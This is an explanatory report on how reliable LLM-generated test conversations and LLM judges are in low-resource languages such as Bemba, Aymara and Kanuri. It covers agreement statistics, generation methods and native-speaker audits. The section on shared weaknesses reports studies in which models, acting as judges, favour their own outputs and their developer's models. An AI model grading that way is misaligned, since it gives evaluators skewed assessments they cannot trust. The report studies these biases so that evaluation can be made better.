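# Reliability of LLM-generated test data and LLM judges in low-resource languages

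## Low-resource languages, generated test data and LLM judges

Developers usually test a chatbot by asking it many questions and grading the answers. In English, they can use published test sets and easily hire graders. In Bemba, a language of Zambia, or Aymara, a language of the Andes, a suitable test set may not exist and qualified graders are hard to find. Some teams therefore use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, for both tasks. One model, the generator, writes the test conversations. Another model, the judge, grades the responses, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge.

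Using LLMs to generate and grade test data is cheap, and for some languages it may be the only option a team can afford. But models learn a language from text, and low-resource languages have the least of it. The generator may write badly, the judge may grade badly, and a team that doesn't read the language can't easily notice either problem.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and little labelled data, meaning text that people have marked with the right answer, translation or category. There is no fixed cutoff, and *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found limited consensus on what the term means in the 150 papers it reviewed. In machine translation, a common threshold is one million parallel documents, which are mostly single sentences with their translations. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) covers 1,600 languages and revises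 this threshold because a single cutoff is too coarse for so many.

Researchers most often cite the scale from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six classes, using the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. Each dataset counted once, whatever its size.

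| Class | Data in 2020 | Example | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none of either kind | Warlpiri | 2,191 |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Fijian | 222 |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu | 19 |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian | 28 |
| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Vietnamese | 18 |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English | 7 |

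*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. This cut-off is workable, but it makes 99% of the languages in the table low-resource, including both Indonesian, which has roughly 200 million speakers, and Warlpiri.

The scale is also out of date. Wikipedia was a reasonable measure when models trained on it, but today's models train on crawls of the whole web. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much of its text the crawls contain. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *BYOL* and instead sort languages by word count in a cleaned web corpus, where up to 5 million words is "extreme-low" and up to 2 billion is "low". Speaker numbers can't replace such a count, because Icelandic has a lot of text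 despite its few speakers, while Saraiki has millions of speakers and little text.

*ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel texts that exist for them. The 2020 classes still mostly match the order of these scores. When two languages come from different classes, the one in the higher class has the higher score 96.2% of the time. But the classes explain only 61% of the variation in scores. Scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60, and nearly half of the languages in that class have at least one digital resource. One limitation of the index is that a language gets credit for appearing in a corpus or in a model's list of languages, no matter how poor the data.

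Performance varies just as widely. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measures how much meaning survives, on a scale from 0 to 1, when models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Averaged over models, German scored 0.88, Maltese 0.74 and Fijian 0.29. Maltese is a class 2 language with a tiny share of the web, but it is an official language of the European Union, and Burkert and colleagues suggest that official translations and steady investment have raised its score. They also found that the low-resource penalty shrank with successive model releases.

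How well a model supports a language also depends on the task. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0, by now an old model, sorted texts by topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. Translation into African languages was the hardest task for every model. Generating test data requires writing in the language, and a model that can tell a Zulu text about football from one about politics may still be unable to write a believable Zulu conversation.

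So a language's class is a starting guess about how well models will perform in it, and often nobody has measured their actual performance. Massoud and Ahmadi found that only 210 languages appear in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks they checked.

### The evaluation chain

Suppose a team has built a chatbot that gives health information and wants to release it in a class 1 language that none of its engineers reads. A generator writes 1,000 conversations in which users ask about a child's fever, a missed dose or a vaccination. The chatbot responds to each, and a judge labels every response acceptable or unacceptable. The team tells its managers that 92% of the responses were acceptable and reports no other figure.

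Errors can enter at every step of this chain. The generator may write sentences that read like translated English, which no local patient would type, or it may repeat itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of the time to write varied source texts in Bemba and Aymara. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts, 22.3% heavily repeated the same four-word sequences, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude Opus 4's.

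The test is meant to find the chatbot's own errors, but problems in the test conversations can distort the results. A garbled question can make a good chatbot answer badly, while a chatbot that would fail with real patients may still do well on stilted textbook questions.

The judge also has to understand the response. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences that depend on grammatical features English lacks, then asked models whether each contained a mistake. One Fijian sentence about eating fish used *kana*, "to eat" without an object, where the grammar requires *kania*, "to eat something", and three of five models failed to flag the error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of 53 models scored 0.36. The linguists had deliberately kept sentences that at least two models misjudged, so the score reflects hard cases rather than everyday reading. For anyone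 choosing a judge, the more useful finding is that the models tended to accept faulty text. A judge with the same tendency would inflate a chatbot's score, although judging health advice is a different task from judging grammar.

Finally, the judge's errors affect the reported score. A score of "92% acceptable" is the share of responses that the judge accepted. If 80% of the responses are acceptable, and the judge accepts 97% of the acceptable ones and 70% of the unacceptable ones, the reported score will be about 92%. Statistical formulas can correct for this, given some human labels.

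### When generator and judge share a weakness

An LLM judge can catch the generator's mistakes only if the two models make different mistakes.

In the health scenario, the generator uses a word for "fever" that in fact means hot weather. The chatbot, perhaps running on a related model, also reads the word as "fever" and gives sound advice for one. The judge reads it the same way and accepts the answer. Every step looks consistent, but a native speaker would find the exchange baffling. As an invented example, say the generator misuses a word in 20% of conversations and the judge overlooks 20% of such mistakes. If the two kinds of error are independent, 4% of conversations contain an unnoticed error, but if the judge misreads exactly the words the generator misuses, the figure is 20%.

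Gaps shared by the generator and the judge can also keep a difficulty out of the test. A generator that can't write a regional idiom won't include it, so the test never includes the idioms on which the judge would have failed. For example, Xu and colleagues found that Bemba texts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro were much easier to translate when the model wrote an English translation alongside them than when it wrote the Bemba alone. An automatic error score fell from 8.49 for the Bemba written alone to 2.73 for the Bemba written with a translation. They interpret this as the model avoiding texts it could not translate.

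Their main experiment is the best direct evidence on using one model both to write test data and to judge translations. Each of the three models wrote 200 source texts per language direction, all three translated them, and the model that had written the texts ranked the translations. The researchers then took the rank each model gave itself and subtracted the average rank it received from the other two, so a negative number means the model favoured itself. From Bemba into English, the difference was −0.62 for Claude Opus 4, −0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.20 for GPT-4.1, with only three possible ranks. Averaged over four languages, the bias was larger when the model both wrote and judged than when it only wrote and an unrelated metric scored the translations (for Claude, −0.55 against −0.09). The bias mostly vanished when the source texts were in English and the models translated them into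 Bemba or Aymara.

The proposed explanation is that a model with a weak grasp of a language relies on a few patterns of its own, which it then translates well and rates highly as a judge. A second experiment, with chatbot prompts, only partly supports this. Gemini's bias went from about zero in English to −0.39 in Bemba, but GPT-4.1's hardly changed (−0.21 in English and −0.22 in Bemba). The comparison also had no human rankings, so the "true" order was based only on the other two models' judgments.

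The study measured models favouring their own output, so the danger for the health team is greatest when the chatbot, the generator and the judge all run on one model. That set-up is quite likely in a language that few models handle at all. Choosing a judge from a different company should help, but it probably won't remove the problem, since the companies train on much of the same scarce text.

### Measuring agreement

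The only direct way to check how good the judge is is to have people label some of the same responses and compare the labels. In direct assessment, the judge or the human grades one response by itself, with a score or a pass/fail label. In pairwise comparison, they choose the better of two responses. The health team needs mostly direct assessment, because the better of two answers can still be dangerous.

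Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same label. It is simple to understand but easily inflated. If humans accept 95% of the responses, a judge that accepts every response regardless of content agrees with them 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept the same share of accepts and rejects but assigned them at random. The value of $p_e$ is the product of the two raters' shares of accepts plus the product of their shares of rejects. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance.

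Here are two sets of 100 responses, each with 90% raw agreement.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 90 |
| Both reject | 45 | 0 |
| Only the judge accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the human accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the balanced set, each rater accepts half the items, so $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and kappa is $0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80$. In the lopsided set, each rater accepts 95% of the items, so $p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ and kappa is $-0.005 / 0.095$, or about −0.05.

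Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the agreement was on "yes". Rebalancing the same 53 agreements between "yes" and "no" raised it to 0.77. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear once one label covers more than about 60% of the items. The paper recommends AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to imbalance.

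That would be bad advice for the health team. AC1 for the lopsided set is a high 0.89, even though the judge accepted all five responses that the human rejected. The judge's sensitivity, the share of human-accepted responses that it also accepts, is 90 out of 95. Its specificity, the share of human-rejected responses that it also rejects, is 0 out of 5. A kappa near zero fairly describes a judge that caught none of the bad answers. But that description rests on only five items, and a judge that normally catches 40% of bad answers would miss all five about 8% of the time. It is sensible to report sensitivity and specificity beside kappa, with the counts.

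Kappa can also be undefined, because the formula gives 0/0 if the judge and the human both accept every item. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records such cases as 0 by convention, so a reported kappa of 0 may mean that the two agreed on every item.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa is large in published work on judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a standard set of English conversations. The judge with the highest kappa had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Part of the difference arises because the raw figure leaves out items that humans called a tie. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, as the two sets above show, although Norman and colleagues say they raise it.

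All these numbers depend on which humans supply the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%.

Pass/fail labels with two raters are the simplest case. For more than two raters there is Fleiss' kappa. For ordered scores, such as 1 to 5, a weighted kappa penalises a near miss less than a wild one. Krippendorff's alpha copes with several raters, ordered scores and missing labels at once:

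$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, larger differences between scores count more. The values are interpreted like those of kappa.

Rank correlation asks whether judge and human put the responses in the same order. Spearman's version, with $n$ items and no ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

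where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. (Scores from 1 to 5 always produce ties, and software then correlates averaged ranks.) It runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. A judge that scores every response exactly one point too high still gets a perfect 1. That does no harm if the aim is to rank chatbots, and a great deal if the aim is to decide whether one chatbot clears a safety threshold.

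Burkert and colleagues used both statistics to check the judges behind their translation scores. On 300 items, alpha was 0.82 among three judges and 0.69 among three professional linguists. The average judge score and the average human score had a rank correlation of 0.79, and the result was no worse for low-resource languages. Because the judges were given only the English original and the text translated back into English, these results don't show that they can read Fijian.

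### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it judges the same response again, and valid if that verdict is right. A judge that accepts every response is perfectly reliable but not valid, because it also accepts the bad ones.

Norman and colleagues found less extreme cases among real models. They had judges repeat pairwise comparisons several times and also swapped the order of the two responses. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with test-retest scores above 0.95, but favoured one position. The response in Qwen's preferred position won about 69% of the time, compared with near 50% for an unbiased judge.

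The same caution applies to consistency across languages, which a team can measure by giving the judge the same content in several languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measure it this way and point out that a judge can be consistent by being uniformly wrong. Inconsistency is more informative because it reveals errors without human labels. If a judge accepts an answer in English and rejects a faithful translation of it, at least one of the verdicts is wrong.

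Some reliability coefficients describe the set of responses being judged rather than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that measures the internal consistency of a test's items, on the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5. The result was 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 on reference verdicts with no scoring errors, so a flawless judge would have received practically the same value. Calculating the coefficient on error-free labels as well is an easy way to check for this, if such labels are available.

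## Producing test conversations in the target language

For a test conversation, the health team mostly needs the user's side: opening questions, follow-up messages and some idea of who is asking. The chatbot supplies the replies when the test runs. Native speakers can write this material or correct a translation of it, or a model can write it. Using native speakers less makes the test cheaper but usually makes the language worse. How much worse depends heavily on the target language and the model.

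### Native speakers as writers

The team recruits speakers, gives each a situation, such as a child who has had a fever since yesterday, and asks them to write the messages they would send. A second speaker checks the messages for mistakes. Recruiting speakers is the best way to get the spellings, loanwords and half-sentences that real users type.

Hiring people to produce the conversations is also the slowest method, and finding them can be harder than paying them. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) could not find anyone to rate 100 sentences in Somali, a language with more than 20 million speakers.

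Conversations written by people have faults too, because the writers typically do what the instructions ask and little else. In PersonaChat, a widely used English dataset, every pair of writers had the same instruction, to get to know each other. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 29 kinds of conversation for its own dialogues, and getting to know each other is one of them. The paper also cites an experiment which estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers used LLMs to complete their tasks. A team that pays people to write conversations in Bemba in order to avoid machine-written text may therefore receive it anyway.

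### Translation from English

A team can instead machine-translate English conversations and pay a bilingual native speaker to correct the output, a process called post-editing. Correcting a decent draft is faster than writing from scratch, but the time saved disappears if most sentences need rebuilding. Translation also produces parallel items, so the team can compare the chatbot or the judge across languages on the same content.

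Translated conversations typically still resemble English ones. Njifenjou and colleagues point out that they carry traces of the source language and lack the names, places and habits of the people who speak the target language. Even after correction, a message in flawless Bemba can still be about whether insurance covers a visit to urgent care. The editor can replace such details, but each replacement makes the test items less parallel across languages.

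A cheaper method leaves out the editor. A model writes the conversations in English, and the same model or another one translates them. This takes almost no human work, but the quality of the conversations then depends on the translation. De Gibert and colleagues had GPT-4o translate proceedings of the European Parliament into seven languages, and native speakers of five of them scored 100 sentences each from 0 to 100. In Macedonian and Ukrainian, more than 92% of the sentences scored 80 or higher. The researchers call scores below 40 unacceptable, and roughly 30% of the sentences in Basque and Icelandic and about 40% in Georgian scored below that level.

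These figures are rough guides, because only one person rated the Georgian sentences and parliamentary speech is very different from a worried parent's text message. But they do show how few bad translations a simple automatic check catches. Before the rating, the researchers ran a language identification program over all the translations, and it discarded about 0.45% of them. Such a program can't detect a bad translation that is still recognisably Georgian.

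### Direct generation

In direct generation, the team prompts a model to write in the target language, specifying the kind of user, the topic and the tone. The team generates text in batches and filters the results. Generating a test set this way takes little computing time. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) needed about 283 hours on one high-end graphics processor to generate a billion tokens (word fragments) with the open model Gemma 3. At that rate, a thousand conversations of a thousand tokens each would take about 17 minutes.

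DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, tested the method in ten African languages. To get text for training speech recognition, they asked several models for sentences of 5 to 15 words, each with an English translation, on 34 themes. Linguists who were native speakers, usually two or three per language, rated the shuffled sentences. They scored readability and naturalness from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no on whether the grammar was correct.

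| Language | Best-rated model | Readability | Judged grammatical | Readability of lowest-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.14 | 93% | 5.35 |
| Bambara | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.08 | 82% | 3.72 |
| Northern Somali | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.06 | 49% | 5.97 |
| Dholuo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.91 | 78% | 3.45 |
| Chichewa | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.88 | 75% | 5.00 |
| Wolof | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.77 | 93% | 5.04 |
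| Hausa | GPT-4o | 5.67 | 59% | 5.14 |
| Twi | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.53 | 62% | 4.35 |
| Kinande | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.61 | 26% | 1.77 |
| Kanuri | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.67 | 2% | 1.18 |

At least one model scored above 5 in eight of the ten languages, but every model stayed below 4 in Kanuri and Kinande, both class 0 languages. DeRenzi and colleagues treat 5 as good enough, based on their own judgment of what works for training speech recognition. A test needs a stricter standard, since the best model in Hausa scored 5.67 even though the one linguist who rated that language found 41% of the model's sentences ungrammatical. After extra training on human translations, GPT-4o's readability score in Kanuri, the weakest language, fell from 1.55 to 1.18.

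A typical fault of direct generation is drift into a bigger neighbouring language. Some of GPT-4o's "Kanuri" was good Hausa. Manoj and colleagues saw the same problem in India, where a request for Gujarati text based on a news article about the Telangana government produced Telugu, the state's main language.

Generated text can also be repetitive. When DeRenzi and colleagues generated 700,000 Chichewa sentences with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 37% were unique. With the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 86% of a somewhat smaller set were unique. The share of unique sentences fell as the volume grew, so a test of 1,000 conversations should have less repetition, especially if the team varies the topic and the user in each prompt.

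Conversations are harder to generate than single sentences because each message has to follow from the last. Njifenjou and colleagues generated whole dialogues in 28 languages besides English, without translating anything and without examples in those languages. A model first wrote short character profiles in the target language, then explained why two of these characters were talking. Finally, two copies of the model played the characters for 4 to 10 turns each. To test a chatbot, a team could keep the first character as the user and replace the second with the chatbot.

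The results are hard to trust for low-resource languages, because most of the grades come from GPT-4o. It scored conversations by the best model overall, Llama 3.1 8B, at 4.61 in English, 3.57 in Swahili and 2.26 in Yoruba. Human volunteers rated dialogues in only five languages, all of which have plenty of text available. They ranked the same model first as GPT-4o did, but gave its Spanish conversations 3.72, compared with GPT-4o's 4.67. Since GPT-4o scored the Spanish conversations almost a point higher than people did, its Swahili score may well be too high, and the Yoruba score is poor even if it is accurate. All the generators were small models, and current ones should do better.

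### Direct generation compared with translation

Manoj and colleagues compared the two cheapest methods in ten Indian languages, using six open models. Annotators, who couldn't see the models' names, scored each text from 1 to 5 on grammar, faithfulness to the prompt, overall quality, factual accuracy and length.

Direct generation produced better grammar for five of the six models, by up to 0.67 points. Averaged over all five criteria, it was ahead for three models, behind for two and level for one. If we leave out the length criterion, which hardly matters in a test conversation, direct generation was ahead for four models, level for Llama 4 Scout and behind for Llama 4 Maverick.

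These averages hide large differences between languages. When writing directly in the target language, Gemma 3 scored 4.24 in Punjabi and 1.20 in Oriya. The researchers chose direct generation for nine languages, both direct generation and translation from English for Tamil, and translation alone for Kannada. Nearly all the scores for single languages are multiples of 0.1, which suggests about ten texts per model and language, so small differences between the two methods mean little. Direct generation is a sensible default, but trying both makes sense for a team with a strong translation system for its language.

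The same project tested two easy changes to the prompt and measured how much of the output automatic filters discarded. Giving the model a source document in the target language instead of English lowered the discard rate in all eight languages tested. Keeping the instructions in English lowered it in five of the eight, most in Gujarati (16% discarded, against 24% with Gujarati instructions), and made almost no difference in the others. For the health team, this would mean writing the instructions in English and supplying a local health leaflet in the target language.

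### Human examples and word lists

People can put a small amount of work into the prompt rather than the finished test. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared seven prompting strategies in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili. Four open models wrote 100 short texts for each category in three classification tasks, such as recognising what a user wants from a virtual assistant. The prompts contained different combinations of a category description and ten real examples, in English or the target language. Some strategies added a revision step, in which the model discarded its own bad texts.

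The researchers then trained a small classifier on the generated texts and tested it on real ones. In the assistant task, its average F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, here out of 100) was 82.5 when the prompts contained only descriptions, 87.7 with descriptions, target-language examples and revision, and 92.8 when the classifier was trained on the same amount of real data. In the other two tasks, target-language examples with revision worked best. Welsh remained difficult, and the best strategy in the assistant task scored 77.2, compared with 91.5 for real data.

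These results measure how useful the texts are for training, not whether they make a good test. A classifier can learn to associate the Welsh word for rain with weather even from a garbled sentence, but that sentence would make a bad test question. In the assistant task, the strategies also produced texts about equally similar to real ones, yet the classifiers trained on them differed in quality. The advice to include target-language examples probably carries over to test data, but the sizes of the gains don't.

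The revision step may also be unreliable, since it depends on the same grasp of the language as the writing. In the topic task, Gemma 3 4B discarded 65% of its Welsh texts, while Llama 3 70B discarded less than 1% of its texts across all languages. The larger model may have written better text or checked it less strictly.

For languages that models barely know, a dictionary can supply what is missing. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, tried this in six Southeast Asian languages, including Acehnese and Hitu, two Indonesian languages with very little digital text. Their method works as follows:

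1. Take a dictionary with English equivalents, and estimate how common each word is from how often its English equivalent appears in books.
2. Have one native speaker write 40 sentences and five paragraphs with words from the dictionary.
3. For each new text, pick a topic at random and draw 300 candidate words, 30 of them common and 270 rarer ones related to the topic.
4. Give the model three of the human examples and the 300 words, and ask it to use whichever words fit.

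Two native speakers of each language rated fluency from 1 to 5. The scores below are averages across three models for short paragraphs, the closest text in the study to a conversation.

| Language | Topic only | With human examples | With examples and word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitu | 1.61 | 2.12 | 2.83 |
| Acehnese | 2.63 | 2.74 | 3.44 |
| Minangkabau | 3.42 | 3.58 | 3.92 |
| Javanese | 4.39 | 4.23 | 3.81 |
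| Vietnamese | 4.72 | 4.52 | 3.54 |
| Indonesian | 4.76 | 4.99 | 4.81 |

The word list helped in the three languages the models knew least but did harm in Javanese and Vietnamese. The annotators blamed the dictionaries. The Vietnamese dictionary contained correct but rarely used words, and the Javanese one reflected the speech of Yogyakarta, while the annotator spoke a different dialect. A team should have a speaker from the intended region review the dictionary before using it.

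Sinanta and colleagues also report that the share of words outside the target language fell from 84% to 6% in Hitu. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a word counts as Hitu only if it is in a dictionary of just 1,347 entries, and the prompt takes its word list from that same dictionary. The fluency ratings are better evidence, but text with a score of 2.83 would still need a lot of correction before anyone could use it in a test. Randomly drawn words are also a problem for test data, because they push the conversation towards whatever happens to be drawn. The health team would do better to choose the topics itself and give the model a vocabulary for each.

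### Choosing a generator

Most languages have no ranking of generators, and a model's general reputation is a poor substitute. In the ratings by DeRenzi and colleagues, GPT-4o scored highest in Hausa but trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by almost two and a half points in Dholuo. Newer models are not necessarily better either, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below its predecessor in Bambara, Twi, Kinande and Kanuri.

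Both models are old now, and there is less evidence on their successors. Sinanta and colleagues used 2026 models, but only cheap ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored frontier models on translating texts through sequences of languages and back. On African and South American languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model scored 43.7, although several models did well on languages with more available text. Translating is a different task from writing conversations, but gaps this large suggest that choosing the wrong model could ruin a test.

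Another LLM can choose the translation model, but it may favor models from its own developer. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 for a blind comparison of translations by nine models against those of an older translation system in 40 languages, and GPT-5.2-chat ranked first. The judge and eight of the nine candidates came from OpenAI.

Native speakers may rate a model's language quite differently from LLM judges. In Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, LLM judges rated the language of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, slightly above that of YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B (2.66 against 2.56). Three native speakers rated YandexGPT far higher, at 3.82 against 2.33 (*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, 2026).

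Automatic scores can still filter out weak candidates. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), one such score agreed with a native speaker's ranking on 97.4% of pairs comparing a frontier model with a small one, but on only 59.8% of pairs comparing two frontier models, where guessing would give 50%.

The final choice should therefore rest on a small blind comparison with native speakers. This version adapts the procedure of DeRenzi and colleagues to conversations:

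1. Pick three or four models from different companies. If translation into the language is decent, enter "write in English, then translate" as another candidate.
2. Give every candidate the same prompts, and have each write about 50 user messages on the topics of the real test.
3. Shuffle the messages and hide the models' names. Mix in some messages by native speakers and a few in the nearest big language.
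4. Ask five or six native speakers to rate every message. They first decide whether it is in the right language, then rate how natural it is and mark any errors.
5. Compare the average ratings and also the share of messages without a serious fault.
6. Have the winner write a second batch, preferably whole conversations, and rate that before generating the full test.

The messages in the neighbouring language are meant to catch misunderstandings like the one that occurred with Kanuri. When ten linguists rated sentences from four models, three ranked GPT-4o first, and two of those gave it averages of 6.6 or more out of 7. The other seven gave it 1.4 or less. The lead reviewer then identified the sample as Hausa, which the instructions required raters to mark down. A few planted Hausa sentences would have exposed the misunderstanding at the start. Raters also need to agree on what counts as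 an error. Dholuo speakers, for example, accept both *sa* and *saa* as spellings of the same word.

In the same experiment, the averaged ratings reached moderate reliability with six linguists and 50 sentences for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with five linguists and 35 sentences for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding linguists improved reliability more than adding sentences. A team that can find only two or three linguists should at least have each of them rate every model, because in four of the ten languages the ratings depended more on the linguist than on the model.

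With 50 messages per model, a gap of less than about half a point on a 7-point scale could easily be chance if the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2, as Claude's did in Bambara. The second measure in step 5 can then serve as a tiebreaker. In Northern Somali, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had nearly the same readability ratings (6.06 and 6.03), but the linguists judged 78% of GPT-4o's sentences grammatical and only 49% of Claude's.

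Sometimes one model far outperforms the others, and then it is probably also the best candidate for the judge. Using it both to write the test and to judge the responses risks the self-preference that Xu and colleagues measured in Bemba. If the team can afford some human writing, it makes sense to have native speakers write the test and keep the model for judging, since the 1,000 opening messages only have to be written once, while every new version of the chatbot produces another 1,000 responses to grade.

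## Checking generated conversations before using them

Before the health team runs the chatbot on its 1,000 generated conversations, it needs to know whether a native speaker would accept the language and whether the chatbot's score on them would be close to its score with real patients. Conversations written in flawless language can still fail the second check if they are too easy or leave out much of what patients ask about.

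### How much native speakers change

In *BaatCheet*, Dasari, Bodana and colleagues (2026) counted the changes that native speakers made to generated dialogues while building a corpus of informal conversation in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu to train translation systems. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, turned news articles and short stories into chats between two friends. An existing machine-written dataset supplied chats in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Native speakers read a sample of 344 dialogues (4,487 turns) and edited whatever was wrong or unnatural. They changed 37.24% of the turns, and 71.8% of the dialogues needed at least one change.

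| Source of the dialogues | Dialogues read | Dialogues changed | Turns changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 50 | 8% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Tamil news | 48 | 56% | 18% | 5% |
| Hindi news | 49 | 69% | 28% | 4% |
| Telugu news | 48 | 79% | 46% | 18% |
| Telugu stories | 50 | 94% | 32% | 7% |
| Tamil stories | 50 | 96% | 42% | 10% |
| Hinglish chat | 49 | 100% | 66% | 22% |

Hindi, Tamil and Telugu all have far more digital text than Bemba, so the same model would probably do worse in Bemba. A current model should do better in all four languages. Some of the changes were also stylistic, since the instructions asked editors to loosen sentences that were grammatical but stiff. In the Hindi news dialogues, editors changed 28% of the turns but only 4% of the words.

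The Hinglish result is more worrying because the editors changed every dialogue they read, even though the researchers had already prompted a model to remove unnatural pronouns and robotic phrasing from those chats. Cleanup by a model evidently doesn't replace editing by a native speaker.

The two overall percentages also show how the faults are distributed. The average dialogue has 13 turns. If each turn had a 37.24% chance of needing a change, independently of the others, a dialogue would escape with probability

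$$(1 - 0.3724)^{13} \approx 0.002$$

and the editors would have changed over 99% of the dialogues. They changed 71.8%, so the faults cluster, with many in some dialogues and none in others. Much of the clustering comes from differences between the sources. The same calculation done separately for each source, with its own error rate and average length, predicts changes in about 82% of dialogues. The remaining gap is clustering within a source. In Telugu news, for example, independent faults would have touched 99% of the dialogues, but a fifth needed no change at all.

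An audit should therefore sample whole conversations and spread them over every topic, type of user and prompt. The sample size that matters is closer to the number of conversations than to the number of turns. If faults in the same conversation have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ conversations of $m$ turns are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent turns. With an invented $\rho$ of 0.3, 50 conversations of 13 turns contain 650 turns but are worth only about 141. Reading whole conversations is still right, because some faults are invisible in a single turn.

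### Faults to look for

Pronoun errors are the best example of a fault that can only be found in context. Hindi has three words for "you", the respectful *aap* and the more familiar *tum* and *tu*. A mother who calls the doctor *aap* in one message and *tum* in the next sounds wrong, although each message is fine by itself. Hindi verbs can also show the speaker's gender, so "I am going" is *ja rahi hoon* from a woman and *ja raha hoon* from a man, and a generator may use the wrong form for the speaker. Tamil and Telugu speakers often leave pronouns out, so text that includes every one can be grammatical but sound odd.

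Overly formal language is another common fault. Dasari and colleagues give the example of a Hindi translation that renders "figured out" with a literary phrase about solving riddles, where a friend would say "life set". Everyday Hindi borrows a lot of English like this, but generated text can also contain awkward code-mixing, which combines languages in ways no real speaker would. Automatic tools are poor at measuring code-mixing. The tool Dasari and colleagues used found about 20% code-mixing in their corpus, but it mostly recognises English by its Roman letters and misses English words written in Indian scripts.

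Generators also switch to a bigger neighbouring language, as GPT-4o did when it wrote Hausa instead of Kanuri. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024) reports a subtler form of this, in which Indonesian words or phrases appeared in otherwise good Sundanese sentences. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, write multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Indonesian and in Sundanese, which has 34 million speakers in western Java. In the samples they checked, 69% of the Indonesian questions and 51% of the Sundanese ones were free of errors. They marked 7% of the Sundanese questions and 32% of the sets of answer options as being in the wrong language.

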